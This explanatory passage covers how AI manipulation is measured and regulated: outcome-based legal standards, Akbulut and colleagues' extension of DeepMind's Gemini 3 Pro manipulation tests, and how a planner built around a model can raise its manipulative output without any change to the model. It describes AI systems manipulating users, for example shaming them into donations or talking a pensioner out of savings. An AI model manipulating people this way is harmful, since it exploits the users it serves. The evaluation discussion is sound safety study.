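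Under this standard, a planner that shames someone into giving 30 cents to charity is probably legal, while one that talks a pensioner out of their savings is probably illegal and would usually be fraud anyway. Engagement is harder to judge because each extra message does the user very little harm, but the total over a year may be considerable. Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring small harms because they can add up across a society. They also want tests before release to count attempts at manipulation, since developers can observe these before anyone is harmed. A saved search tree would provide evidence of such attempts, but it couldn't establish the significant harm that the law requires.

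The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Google DeepMind published the results of testing Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation in the model's documentation and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues explain and extend those tests in their study. They cite Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as other developers whose public documents refer to manipulation or related concepts, but they think the available methods for measuring manipulation are limited.

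The method tests a model that follows a prompt, but another company can build a planner, which is a separate program, around that model after its release. The planner's search can change how many manipulative messages reach users without changing the model, so a good test result for the model doesn't guarantee one for the planner.
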